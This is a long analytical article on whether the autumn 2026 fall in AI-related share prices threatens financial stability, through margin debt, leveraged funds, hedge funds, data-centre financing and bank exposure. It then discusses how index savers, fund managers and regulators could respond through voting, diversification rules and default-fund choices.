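A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it endangers the financial system only if it also stops lenders, funds or markets from working, so that a healthy company can't get a loan or a pension fund can't sell its bonds. The size of the loss is a poor predictor of this. Shareholders lost about $7 trillion when the dot-com boom ended in 2000, and the banks survived. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses on American home loans at $565 billion, and those losses helped set off the worst banking crisis since the 1930s.

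Whether a fall in share prices endangers the financial system depends mostly on debt. Ordinary index funds hold AI-exposed stocks with almost no borrowed money. But hedge funds and some small investors borrow to buy the same stocks, and the companies themselves now borrow heavily to build data centres.

### What the Federal Reserve watches

The Federal Reserve reviews the financial system twice a year. It cannot predict shocks, so it looks for vulnerabilities, weak points that would make a shock worse. The *Overview* of its spring report (Federal Reserve, 2026) names four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table gives the Fed's view in November, as summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

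| Vulnerability | Why it matters | The Fed's view in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuations | Prices that are high relative to profits have further to fall | Near the top of their historical range in most markets |
| Borrowing by businesses and households | Borrowers with too much debt default when their income drops | Moderate overall |
| Financial-sector leverage | A small loss can wipe out a bank or fund that holds assets with borrowed money | Banks sound; hedge-fund leverage the highest since the data began in 2013 |
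| Funding risks | Banks and funds that must repay at short notice may have to sell assets in a hurry | Moderate |

High valuations alone lead only to a loss of wealth. The other three vulnerabilities determine whether the loss spreads.

Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $20 of savings and an $80 bank loan, and the bank requires the loan to stay within 80 per cent of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, they are worth $90, and the loan can be no more than $72. The investor has to sell $40 of shares to repay $40 of the loan. If many investors do the same and push the price down by a further 25 per cent, the remaining $50 of shares are worth $37.50, less than the $40 still owed. The investor cannot pay the difference, so the bank loses $2.50.

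The bank has $10 of capital (its owners' money) behind $100 of loans, and its regulator requires 10 cents of capital for every dollar lent. After a loss of $2.50, its remaining $7.50 can support only $75 of loans, so it has to cut its lending by more than $20. The borrowers it turns away may have no connection to the shares.

That chain suggests four tests for any fall in prices:

- Does anyone owe money against the assets?
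- Can anything force the holders to sell?
- Do the losses reach lenders?
- Does credit then shrink?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the damage spreads no further by this route. If the investor had not borrowed, only the investor would have lost money. A ten-year loan with no condition on the share price would not have forced the investor to sell. A bank with $20 of capital could have lost $2.50 and kept lending.

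### Three losses compared

An index fund that has not borrowed has no lender to repay, and investors in these funds withdrew little money in past falls. If about a third of the market tracks an index, as Chinco and Sammon estimate, index investors bore roughly $2.7 trillion of the $8 trillion that shareholders had lost by 20 November. Lenders lost nothing on those holdings, except where an investor had borrowed to buy them.

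Shares lost $7 trillion in the dot-com fall, between March 2000 and October 2002, or about two-thirds of a year's GDP. The $8 trillion lost in autumn 2026 was about a quarter of a year's GDP. Most owners in the dot-com period had paid for their shares in full, and margin loans (loans from brokers to buy shares) came to only about $300 billion.

Lenders lost money mainly on telecom companies, which had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Many bondholders, insurers and banks shared the losses, and most had enough capital to absorb their part. Banks reduced lending to businesses, but mortgage lending kept growing. Eleven American banks failed in 2002.

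Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, said in a 2012 lecture that even if every subprime mortgage (a loan to a borrower with poor credit) had been worthless, the loss would have been about the size of one bad day in the stock market. But investment banks had bought securities backed by these mortgages mostly with borrowed money. Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of little more than 3 per cent in the value of its assets was enough to make it insolvent.

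These firms had also borrowed for very short periods, often overnight. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the firms had to sell assets in a market with few buyers. After Lehman failed in September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that savers treated almost like a bank account, could no longer repay a full dollar per share because it had lent to Lehman. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to borrow. In 2009, 140 American banks failed.

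| | Index fund without debt | Dot-com fall, 2000–02 | Mortgage losses, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | About $2.7tn in autumn 2026 | About $7tn | $565bn on home loans, by the 2008 estimate |
| Does anyone owe money against the assets? | No | Some investors and many telecom companies | Homeowners, banks and investment banks |
| Can anything force the holders to sell? | Only withdrawals | Margin calls on a small part of the market | Yes, when short-term lenders refused to renew |
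| Do losses reach lenders? | No | Yes, but many lenders shared them | Yes, and some had almost no capital |
| Does credit shrink? | No | For businesses, but not for homebuyers | Severely |

Economists still disagree about how much of the 2008 recession the banks caused. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argue that indebted homeowners, whose houses had lost value, would have cut their spending sharply even without a banking panic. Their argument is mostly reassuring about AI-exposed stocks, because few households have borrowed nearly as much against their shares as people borrow against their homes.

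### Margin loans

American brokers may lend a customer at most half the price of most shares. If the customer's own stake later drops below 25 per cent of the shares' value, the broker must demand more money (a margin call) and can sell the shares if the customer doesn't pay. Many brokers set a higher minimum.

An investor who bought $20,000 of an S&P 500 fund on 6 October, $10,000 of it with borrowed money, would have held shares worth $17,680 on 20 November. After subtracting the loan, the investor's stake would have been $7,680, or 43 per cent of the shares' value, so the broker would have had no reason to demand more money. If the investor had bought Nvidia shares instead, they would have been worth $10,500 and the stake would have been $500, or less than 5 per cent.

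At the 25 per cent minimum, a margin call comes once the shares have fallen by a third. Nvidia was 31.9 per cent below its peak in mid-November, and the call would have come the following week. If the investor couldn't pay when the shares had fallen by 40 per cent, the broker would have had to sell $4,000 of the remaining $12,000 in shares. Brokers who delayed risked losses themselves, because another fall of 5 per cent after 20 November would have left the shares worth less than the loan.

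Margin debt, the money investors borrow against their shares, had passed $1.1 trillion by the autumn of 2025, according to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. That was a little under 2 per cent of the value of US shares, roughly the same as in March 2000. The consultancy Continuum Economics warned that the sharp rise in margin debt could amplify a downturn in American shares. The danger is greatest for individual companies that small investors favour. Across the whole market, the debt is small enough that most borrowers could withstand a fall of 10 or 15 per cent without selling.

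### Funds that must sell when prices fall

A leveraged ETF promises a multiple, usually two or three times, of the daily return on an index or one company's shares. To do so, it has to adjust its position at the end of every day.

Suppose a fund has $10 billion of investors' money and promises twice the daily return of an index, so it starts the day with $20 billion of exposure. If the index falls by 5 per cent, the exposure shrinks to $19 billion and the fund loses $1 billion, which leaves it with $9 billion. Its exposure should now be twice that, or $18 billion, so it must sell $1 billion.

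The general formula comes from the same steps. Call the fund's assets A, its multiple L and the day's return r. After the price move, its exposure is A × L × (1 + r). Its assets are now A × (1 + L × r), so the exposure it needs is L times that. Subtracting the first from the second gives the trade:

Trade = A × L × (L − 1) × r

A negative result means the fund sells. For the fund above, 10 × 2 × 1 × (−0.05) is −1, so it sells $1 billion.

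| What the fund promises | L × (L − 1) | Trade by a $10bn fund after a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The index's return | 0 | None |
| Twice the return | 2 | Sells $1bn |
| Three times the return | 6 | Sells $3bn |
| The opposite of the return | 2 | Sells $1bn |
| Twice the opposite | 6 | Sells $3bn |

The funds in the last two rows profit from a fall, which makes them larger, so they have to increase their bets against the index. They therefore trade in the same direction at the end of the day as funds that bet on a rise, so the two groups' trades do not cancel out. Instead of holding the shares, most of these funds use swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the return on the shares. The bank usually owns the shares to cover itself, and sells them when the fund reduces its swap.

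On 20 November the S&P 500 fell by 3.7 per cent, a loss of about $2.4 trillion. If funds promising twice the index's daily return had held $100 billion in total, they would have had to sell $7.4 billion that day. Even if each dollar of selling cut the market's value by five dollars, as Gabaix and Koijen estimate, this would explain only $37 billion of the loss. Leveraged index funds are too small to cause a crash, but they trade together in the last minutes of the day, when their trades can move prices more.

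Single-stock ETFs apply the same formula to one company, whose shares can move much further in a day. When Nvidia rose by 31.5 per cent on 23 November, a $5 billion fund promising twice the stock's return would have had to buy about $3.2 billion of exposure. Tens of billions of dollars of Nvidia shares trade on an ordinary day, so several such funds could have had a noticeable effect on the closing price. The next day, when the stock fell by 5.9 per cent, the same fund would have had to sell nearly $1 billion.

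Over the whole fall, Nvidia lost 47.5 per cent, and a fund that doubled its return each day would have lost at least 72 per cent. The fund's investors would bear that loss, but they cannot owe more than they put in. The bank on the other side of the fund's swap loses money only if the stock falls by more than half in a single day, before the fund can reduce its position.

### Hedge funds

The leveraged-ETF formula also applies to any investor who tries to keep leverage constant. A hedge fund with $10 billion of its clients' money and $50 billion of shares would lose $2.5 billion if the shares fell by 5 per cent, leaving its clients with $7.5 billion. To bring its holdings back to five times that amount, it would have to sell $10 billion of shares, about a fifth of what it held.

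Many hedge funds protect themselves by betting against some shares while they hold others, so a fall in the whole market needn't hurt them. They lose when the shares they hold fall further than the shares they bet against, and because many funds can hold the same shares, they can lose at the same time. A fund that loses on AI stocks may also sell other assets that are easier to sell, such as government bonds, which can disrupt a market that banks and pension funds depend on.

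Regulators have recently become more concerned about this borrowing. In July 2026 the Bank of England found that leverage in equity markets had risen significantly. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, adds that highly leveraged hedge funds are active in many government bond markets and follow similar strategies in several countries. Traders told the Bank that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had helped push up French government bond yields. The effect on British government bonds was limited.

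A concentrated bet on a few popular shares can also hurt banks. Archegos, a firm that invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021 after using swaps to build enormous positions in a few media and technology companies. Several banks had supplied the swaps, and none knew how much the others had supplied. Together they lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. This loss, spread over several banks, did not cause a crisis. Trading continued normally and no bank failed at the time, although Credit Suisse needed rescuing two years later after further scandals.

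### The debt behind the data centres

Borrowing to build data centres could do more damage than borrowing to buy shares, because the lenders include insurers, bond funds and banks. The Fed gave the subject its own section for the first time in November. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. It made up about 31 per cent of this year's investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. (Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe.)

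The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt of this kind is outstanding. Private loans add to this, but nobody has a full count of them. The publicly traded debt is similar in dollars to American subprime mortgages in 2007, which totalled about $1.3 trillion, although the economy is now more than twice as large. But the largest borrowers today are companies such as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which earn large profits from other businesses and could repay the debt even if the data centres fell short of expectations.

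Smaller companies are a greater worry. A developer might create a separate company that builds one data centre and borrows against a lease signed by a large technology company. If the tenant is an AI start-up, a larger firm may guarantee the rent, or promise to cover the shortfall if the chips are worth less than expected when the loan ends. These guarantees let a weak borrower use a strong company's credit, and they normally do not appear as debt in the strong company's accounts.

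The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of such promises at seven firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle), against about $800 billion of ordinary debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the figure from the companies' own filings:

| Promise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases that have not started yet | $1,140bn |
| Contracts to buy supplies, energy and other goods | $1,930bn |
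| Guarantees for other companies | $115bn |
| Total | about $3,180bn |

Most of the $3 trillion is therefore future bills that very profitable companies will pay for buildings or electricity, so it should not be read as hidden debt. The total also counts payments due over decades at face value. A rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, though at an interest rate of 5 per cent it is worth about $12.5 billion today.

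The guarantees are a small part of the total, but they could transmit losses fastest. In August, after the date of the Fed's figures, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI is due to pay the rent, and Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. The cap is about equal to Nvidia's revenue for three months, and it declines over 20 years. But Nvidia would probably have to pay when demand for AI was weak and its own sales were falling. Lenders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the protection weakens when they need it.

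A fall in share prices does not necessarily lead to defaults on this debt. A data centre whose tenant pays the rent can repay its loans whatever Nvidia's shares are worth. However, disappointing AI profits could both lower share prices and leave the tenant unable to pay. Low share prices also make it harder for young AI companies to raise money by selling shares, and many of them need that money to pay their rent.

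### Private credit and life insurers

Lichtenberg reports that much of the riskier debt ends up outside the banks, with life insurers, private lenders and bond funds that specialise in lower-rated companies. Private credit is lending by funds instead of banks. Some of these funds, called business development companies, lend mostly to mid-sized American firms and take money from ordinary investors.

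Investors in some of these funds already want to withdraw their money. The Fed found that business development companies' share prices had dropped, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was flowing out than in. These limits keep funds from having to sell loans at whatever price they can get, but they also leave investors without their money. A fund with no new money makes fewer loans, so private credit can shrink even if no fund is forced to sell.

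Unlike hedge funds, life insurers have customers who usually commit their money for years. But insurers owe fixed sums and have little capital compared with their assets. An insurer that has $100 of assets and owes its customers $92 has $8 of capital, so losing half the value of $10 of data-centre loans would cost it more than half its capital. If interest rates rise, customers may also cancel old policies to buy new ones that pay more, and the insurer then has to find cash while its bonds are worth less. The Fed judged life insurers' leverage to be high by historical standards. Insurers have the most to lose if they hold private loans, which they could not sell quickly, and have also guaranteed customers against a fall in share prices.

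### How much could the banks lose?

Banks are connected to all these lenders. A Boston Fed study found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade (reported in Volkova, 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). A simplified example of a data centre shows why the connection is hard to see.

Suppose a data centre costs $100. The owners put in $20, a private credit fund lends $20, and a bank lends $60 and is first in line to be repaid. The fund has also borrowed $8 from the bank. If the project fails and a buyer pays $70 for the building and equipment, the owners lose everything, the fund recovers $10, and the bank is repaid in full. If the buyer pays only $45, the bank loses $15 on its loan to the project and the $8 it lent to the fund. A supervisor who looked only at the direct loan would miss about a third of the bank's loss.

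In November the Fed estimated that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of AI exposure. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the figure covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special companies set up to finance computing, private credit vehicles and utilities. It therefore counts a loan to Microsoft the same way as a loan to a half-built data centre. International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) reports that banks had also committed more than $2.8 trillion to other financial institutions of all kinds. The two figures probably overlap.

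If the banks lost a tenth of the $1 trillion, they would lose $100 billion. The Fed's 2025 stress test examined 22 large banks in a hypothetical deep recession in which share prices halved. Together they would lose about $550 billion, and all would stay above their minimum capital. By that standard, a $100 billion loss on AI lending would be painful but manageable. The risk would be greater if the AI loss came during such a recession, on top of the $550 billion, or if a few banks bore most of it.

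At the Fed's meeting on 27 and 28 October, several officials warned that supervisors' data might miss banks' exposure through other lenders, including credit lines to private credit funds. A fund in trouble can draw on its credit line, which increases the bank's loan just as the borrower weakens. Place (2026), in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, warns that the damage from failed AI investments could spread from the banks to the rest of the economy.

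### What the central banks concluded in November

The Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England published reviews in November 2026. They agree that banks are in good condition and that the main danger comes from the links between banks and other lenders.

| Central bank | Information used | On AI | On banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 13 November | Mostly up to 28 October | Fast-growing debt and complex financing could create vulnerabilities | Sound and resilient |
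| European Central Bank | Some market data up to 10 November | Share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts | No material direct exposure to a correction, but possible losses through other lenders |
| Bank of England, 26 November | Includes some of the autumn's market swings | Financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" | UK banking system has been resilient |

The ECB's review also warns that real demand is hard to judge because the companies finance their own customers. A supplier that lends to its buyers can report strong sales for a while, even if the buyers never earn enough to repay it. In the euro area, the ECB is more worried about investment funds and other non-bank lenders, which could lose money on similar assets at the same time.

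In a New York Fed survey cited in the Fed's report, 87 per cent of the people asked in September and October named AI as one of the main risks to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in the Fed's May report. The samples were small, with AI named by about 20 of 23 people this time and 10 of 20 before. Not all of the latest group were thinking about share prices. According to *聯儲局調查*, an article in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), their worries about AI included cyberattacks and complicated financing as well as disappointing profits. A broad fall in the prices of risky assets came second, named by 52 per cent.

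Several respondents to the spring survey had already named doubts about AI valuations as a possible trigger for such a fall (Federal Reserve, *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, 2026). Respondents answered the autumn survey before Nvidia's troubles in November, so their answers reflect worry during the boom, not a reaction to the sell-off.

The Fed's judgement on banks is more informative than the survey because it is based on their accounts. Banks' capital was close to a historical high, but they still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate bonds and loans, which would grow if long-term rates rose again. *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives a similar account of the October minutes, in which officials thought that high share prices and hedge-fund borrowing were the most obvious weak points and that strong banks and households would limit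 the damage from a severe shock.

That seems a fair reading of the evidence, except that the AI companies' guarantees protect lenders only as long as those companies stay strong. The Fed notes that large technology firms could absorb losses that would otherwise fall on weaker borrowers and their lenders. But if seven companies guarantee most of the sector's obligations, a problem at one of them could worry lenders to many projects at once. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned on 16 November that secrecy can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

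### The tests in autumn 2026

Some investors had certainly borrowed against AI shares in the autumn, and anyone who had borrowed the maximum to buy Nvidia at its peak would have faced a margin call by 20 November. The total amount of forced selling is unknown. FINRA publishes margin debt monthly, with a lag of several weeks, and the Federal Reserve's figures for hedge funds take longer. *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, part of the Fed's May 2026 report, included hedge fund figures only up to the third quarter of 2025.

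Prices are only indirect evidence of forced selling. In the worst week every sector of the S&P 500 fell, as would happen if indebted investors sold whatever they could, but higher interest rates would have the same effect. The Bank of England found that investors' borrowing and other weaknesses had amplified some market moves, but that the effects had not spread far between markets.

Markets kept working throughout. American exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, and the fall on 20 November was about half that. Anthropic's IPO went ahead in the worst week of the sell-off, and companies can rarely sell new shares in a market that has stopped functioning. In the British government bond market, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices stayed within its normal range.

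In March 2020, the pandemic made investors so desperate for cash that even US government bonds became hard to sell, and the Fed bought more than $1 trillion of them within weeks. The Bank of England's November report, published six days after the lowest close, describes no comparable disruption. It found limited spillovers, which would be hard to reconcile with the collapse of a major fund or broker.

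Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government, widen when lenders expect more defaults. The Fed found that spreads were still narrower than their long-run median in late October, before the worst of the fall. Since the spring, they had barely changed for safer companies and had risen slightly for riskier ones. This evidence covers only the first three weeks of the sell-off, before shares tied to data-centre construction collapsed on 5 November.

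Nothing in the autumn's events therefore shows that losses on shares endangered lenders or caused credit to shrink. This is good evidence about the fast route, in which falling prices trigger margin calls and forced sales, but much weaker evidence about the slow route, in which data-centre companies run out of money and default. WorldCom went bankrupt 28 months after the market peaked in March 2000, whereas by 4 December 2026 only two months had passed since the S&P 500's record.

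The news on 4 December concerned the slow route more than the fast one. The reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets matter to anyone who has lent against the rent it is due to pay. If Nvidia's quarterly filing is late, as other reports suggested, lenders who rely on its guarantees will have to wait for updated figures. Over the next year or two, lenders will learn more from whether tenants pay their rent and developers can renew their loans than from share prices.

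## What could savers, fund managers and regulators change?

An index saver bears the loss when Nvidia's shares fall, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes at Nvidia's annual meeting. Savers can ask for a say in those votes or move some of their money out of AI-exposed companies. Regulators and employers can change what the default funds hold. Each of these changes has a drawback, and voting has the least effect at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders can outvote all other shareholders.

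### How the large managers vote

BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) covers about 154,000 proposals in the year to June 2026. BlackRock followed management's recommendation on about 88 per cent of them. It voted for 88 of the 982 proposals from other shareholders, and for one of the 318 about climate or a company's effects on people. Most proposals about AI fall into those two groups, so BlackRock almost certainly opposed nearly all of them. Vanguard's US funds backed none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals they voted on in 2024.

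BlackRock argues that managers and boards should set a company's strategy, and that most boards act in shareholders' interests. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, two American law professors, suggest that index managers also defer to boards because they earn very little by improving a company. Suppose BlackRock's votes led Nvidia to make a decision that added $100 billion to its value. BlackRock's clients own 8 per cent of Nvidia, so they would gain $8 billion. At a fee of 0.05 per cent, BlackRock would collect an extra $4 million a year. Its voting team has a little over 60 people for more than 12,000 companies, or roughly 200 companies each.

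### What a vote can change

Shareholders elect the directors, cast an advisory vote on executives' pay, and approve mergers and changes to the company's charter. They don't vote on how much to spend on data centres or choose the chief executive. Nvidia's board, for example, reinstated Jensen Huang in November without asking shareholders. Shareholders who dislike such decisions can vote against the directors or file a proposal, which is usually non-binding.

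Shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6 per cent of the votes in 2026, down from 21.4 per cent in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The most popular proposal in 2026, with 18.4 per cent, asked Amazon to report how data centres would affect its emissions targets.

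Founders' extra votes lower such figures at Alphabet and Meta. Shareholders at both companies voted this year on proposals to give each share one vote. The last column of the table shows estimated support among the other shareholders, assuming that all shareholders voted and that the founders voted against the proposals.

| Company | Founders' votes | Support for one vote per share | Support without the founders |
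|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.9% | 31.2% | about 66% |
| Meta | 60.8% | 26.5% | about 68% |

Two-thirds of the outside votes therefore supported a change that failed at both companies. By the same calculation, support for a proposal on the data that the companies use to train AI rises from 10–12 per cent to about 26 per cent. That is still a clear minority, so founder control explains why the voting-rights proposal failed but not why the AI proposals did.

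Meta did not need outside shareholders' votes for the share plan it announced in October. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) describes the plan, which gives shareholders one new non-voting share for every share they own. A committee of independent directors recommended it, and Mark Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1 per cent of the votes, approved it in writing without a shareholder meeting. Zuckerberg will be able to sell some of his new shares without giving up any votes, though an agreement with the company restricts those sales. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, connects the plan to a proposed California wealth tax that could cost him $12 billion. If he sold all his new shares, his stake in Meta's profits would drop from 13 to about 6.5 per cent. The plan therefore lets him bear less of any loss while keeping the same control over a company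 that nearly every index saver owns.

### Letting savers choose a voting policy

Some managers now offer pass-through voting, in which investors pick a voting policy and the fund applies it to their portion of its shares. More than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026). The two largest programmes are BlackRock's, which mostly serves institutions such as pension funds, and Vanguard's, which serves individuals. The table uses figures from BlackRock, including its *2025 Global Voting Spotlight* (2025), and from Vanguard (2026).

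| Programme | Money that could take part | Money that did | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, 2025 | $3.3tn | $784bn | 24% |
| BlackRock, 2026 | $3.96tn | $923bn | 23% |
| Vanguard, 2026 | about $4tn | $151bn | 4% |

BlackRock's programme for letting clients direct votes grew in dollars but fell from 11.4 to 10.5 per cent of its index equity assets. If those clients hold Nvidia in the same proportion as BlackRock's other index clients, they direct less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's votes.

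Vanguard's programme is growing much faster. It went from 82,000 investors with $9 billion in 2025 to 507,000 investors this year. Vanguard added four more funds in November and plans to include all its US share index funds in 2027 (Sebastian, 2026, *Vanguard expands shareholder voting service*). Nearly 80 employers have also joined on behalf of retirement plans with more than a million members, but the members still don't vote because their employer picks the voting policy.

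Letting more fund investors choose how their shares are voted would probably change few results. Weighted by the money they had invested, 38 per cent of Vanguard's participants chose to vote with the company's board, 28 per cent kept the fund's own policy and 12 per cent chose the policy that favours environmental and social proposals. Although 38 per cent of investors under 30 chose that last policy, younger savers have the smallest balances and so the fewest votes.

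The SEC has recently made it easier for managers to vote less. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued on 1 December, confirms that an index fund's manager may agree not to vote at all, or only to abstain. The manager makes this agreement with the fund, so the fund's board gives consent and savers don't have to. A manager may also use mirror voting, which copies the other shareholders. If they split 60 to 40, the manager does too, and the result doesn't change.

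If the index managers abstained or mirrored other shareholders' votes, the remaining shareholders would have more power. Jeff Bezos has about 8.8 per cent of Amazon's votes and the four big index managers have about 21 per cent, so his effective share would rise to about 11 per cent. Managers would no longer control votes on shares whose losses fall on savers, but that control would pass to other shareholders, which is hard to call an improvement for savers.

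Shareholders may also lose a way to raise issues. In September the SEC proposed to drop the federal rule that makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. SEC chair Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, argues that the states should decide whether companies must include these proposals, because Congress never gave the SEC the power to require it. Shareholders could still pay to send out their own ballot papers, but few would spend that much on an advisory proposal.

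### Holding less of the AI companies

A saver who wants to depend less on AI can switch funds. The table starts with $100 in an S&P 500 fund, of which about $28 is in the six large AI companies counted earlier. Returns include dividends, except those for autumn 2026.

| Change | Left in the six companies | When it helped | When it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight S&P 500 fund | about $1 | October 2026: up 4.8%, while the ordinary index fell about 0.9% | 2023 and 2024 together: up 29%, against 58% |
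| Fund that caps each company at 3% | about $17 | Autumn 2026: a loss perhaps 2 points smaller | 2023 and 2024, when the largest companies led |
| World share fund | about $17 | 2025: foreign shares up about 32%, US shares about 18% | Most years from 2010 to 2024 |
| One-fifth moved to US bonds | about $22 | 2008: bonds up 5%, US shares down 37% | 2022: bonds down 13% |

An equal-weight S&P 500 fund puts 0.2 per cent of its money into each company. Technology makes up about 15 per cent of such a fund, compared with about 34 per cent of the ordinary index, according to 吳 (2026) in *科技巨頭震盪引發避險潮 美股等權重ETF報酬翻轉超車*. By late August the largest of these funds held more than $100 billion and was up almost 16 per cent for the year, according to Estrada (2026) in *Why 'equal weight' S&P 500 funds are having a moment*. October was its best month against the ordinary index since April 2009, according to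 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026), which relies on a market newsletter's post.

Equal-weight funds don't reliably fall less in a correction, though 吳 says they usually do. In early 2020 the equal-weight index lost 39 per cent and the ordinary one 34 per cent, because smaller companies suffered more from the pandemic. Equal-weight funds also offered little protection in the worst week of this autumn. Based on the sector falls given earlier, a fund with 15 per cent in technology would have lost roughly 7.4 per cent, against 8.6 per cent for the S&P 500.

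Equal weighting also costs more to run. The largest equal-weight fund charges 0.20 per cent a year, compared with 0.03 per cent for the cheapest S&P 500 funds, and every quarter it has to sell shares that have outperformed and buy shares that have lagged. The approach works only while few people use it. If all the index money in the US market, about $23 trillion, moved to equal weights, the funds would need $46 billion of each company, which is more than many of the smaller ones are worth.

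Capping a fund's holding in a company is a milder step than excluding the company. Without Nvidia, the S&P 500 would have lost about 8.3 per cent between 6 October and 20 November. A fund that held only 3 per cent in Nvidia and spread the difference over the other companies would have lost about 9.5 per cent instead of 11.6. But the cap would also have made the fund keep selling Nvidia as the share price rose.

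Carlson (2026) reports in *A Strange Year in the Stock Market* that emerging markets have outperformed and other international shares have recovered, while cheaply priced American companies have beaten fast-growing ones this year. Carlson wrote this on 17 November, before most of the decline. Foreign shares also carry currency risk, and emerging markets bring back much of the AI exposure through their chipmakers.

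Holding more bonds is the most direct way to lose less when shares fall. Someone who had moved $20,000 of a $100,000 S&P 500 holding into bonds before the October record would have avoided a $2,320 loss on shares by 20 November. Bonds have a lower expected return than shares, although the gap is smaller than it was a few years ago, with ten-year government bonds paying about 5 per cent. Bonds can also fall with shares when interest rates rise, as they did in 2022.

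Tax can outweigh all of this. An American can switch funds inside a 401(k) without paying tax. In an ordinary account, a saver who sells $100,000 of fund shares that cost $50,000 owes $7,500 in tax on the gain at a 15 per cent rate, which is about two-thirds of the loss from the autumn fall.

### Legal limits on concentration

US law doesn't stop an index fund from becoming concentrated, but a fund avoids company tax only if no company makes up more than 25 per cent of its assets and the holdings above 5 per cent add up to no more than half. S&P 500 funds are well inside those limits. Growth and technology funds are at or near them, so their index providers cap the largest weights. FTSE Russell began capping its US growth and value indices in 2025.

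The caps can give companies of nearly the same size very different weights in a fund. In June 2024 Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were nearly equal in size, but the rules of a leading technology-sector index allowed only two very large holdings. The fund that tracks it raised Nvidia's share from about 6 to 21 per cent and cut Apple's to about 4.5 per cent. Savers in the fund had therefore held little Nvidia while its price soared, and the fund then bought a great deal of it at once.

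The second line applies to funds that call themselves "diversified" under the Investment Company Act of 1940. Holdings that each exceed 5 per cent of such a fund's assets may total no more than 25 per cent. At the end of July four companies were above 5 per cent of the S&P 500: Nvidia (7.55), Apple (7.1), Alphabet (5.8) and Microsoft (5.4). Together they made up 25.8 per cent, just over the limit. By late November, on 吳's figures, Apple was about 8 per cent and Microsoft and Nvidia about 6 each, so the total depended on whether Alphabet was above 5 and therefore counted.

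A fund can keep the "diversified" label if only price changes push it over the limits, but it may not then buy more of its large holdings. An index fund has to buy more of them when savers contribute each payday, so it can't keep the label and still track its index. The Investment Company Act normally requires a vote of the fund's investors before it gives up the label. In 2019 the SEC's staff let index funds exceed the limits without a vote when the index itself had become more concentrated, provided they told investors. For savers, only the fund's documents change, because the fund still holds what the index holds.

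European retail funds face a tighter limit, known as 5/10/40, which British law has kept. A fund may put up to 5 per cent of its money into one company, or up to 10 per cent if its holdings above 5 per cent add up to no more than 40 per cent. As an exception, index funds may hold up to 20 per cent in one company, and up to 35 per cent for just one of their holdings when market conditions justify it. The rule therefore restricts a manager who favours Nvidia more than it restricts an index fund that buys it automatically. In July an S&P 500 fund would have met even the 5/10/40 limit. An uncapped fund of the index's technology companies would have had about 22 per cent in Nvidia and roughly 20 per cent in Apple, at the edge of what the exception allows.

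### What employers owe their workers

American employers decide what most 401(k) savers own, because they choose the default fund. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires them to make that choice prudently and only in the savers' interest. Since 2007, employers that use a target-date fund or another approved type as the default have not been liable for market losses just because savers didn't choose the fund themselves. Employers must still select the fund carefully, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that they have a continuing duty to monitor their choices and remove bad ones.

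No rule limits how much of a default fund can be invested in ten companies, but the fear of lawsuits keeps employers close to what other employers do. In 2022, members of about a dozen plans sued because their employers had kept BlackRock's target-date funds, whose returns had trailed rivals'. Judges dismissed most of the cases, but the suits still give a cautious employer a reason to hold what others hold. A default with fewer large American companies would have lagged in 2023 and 2024, and workers could have sued over it, whereas a default that falls along with everybody else's is much easier to defend.

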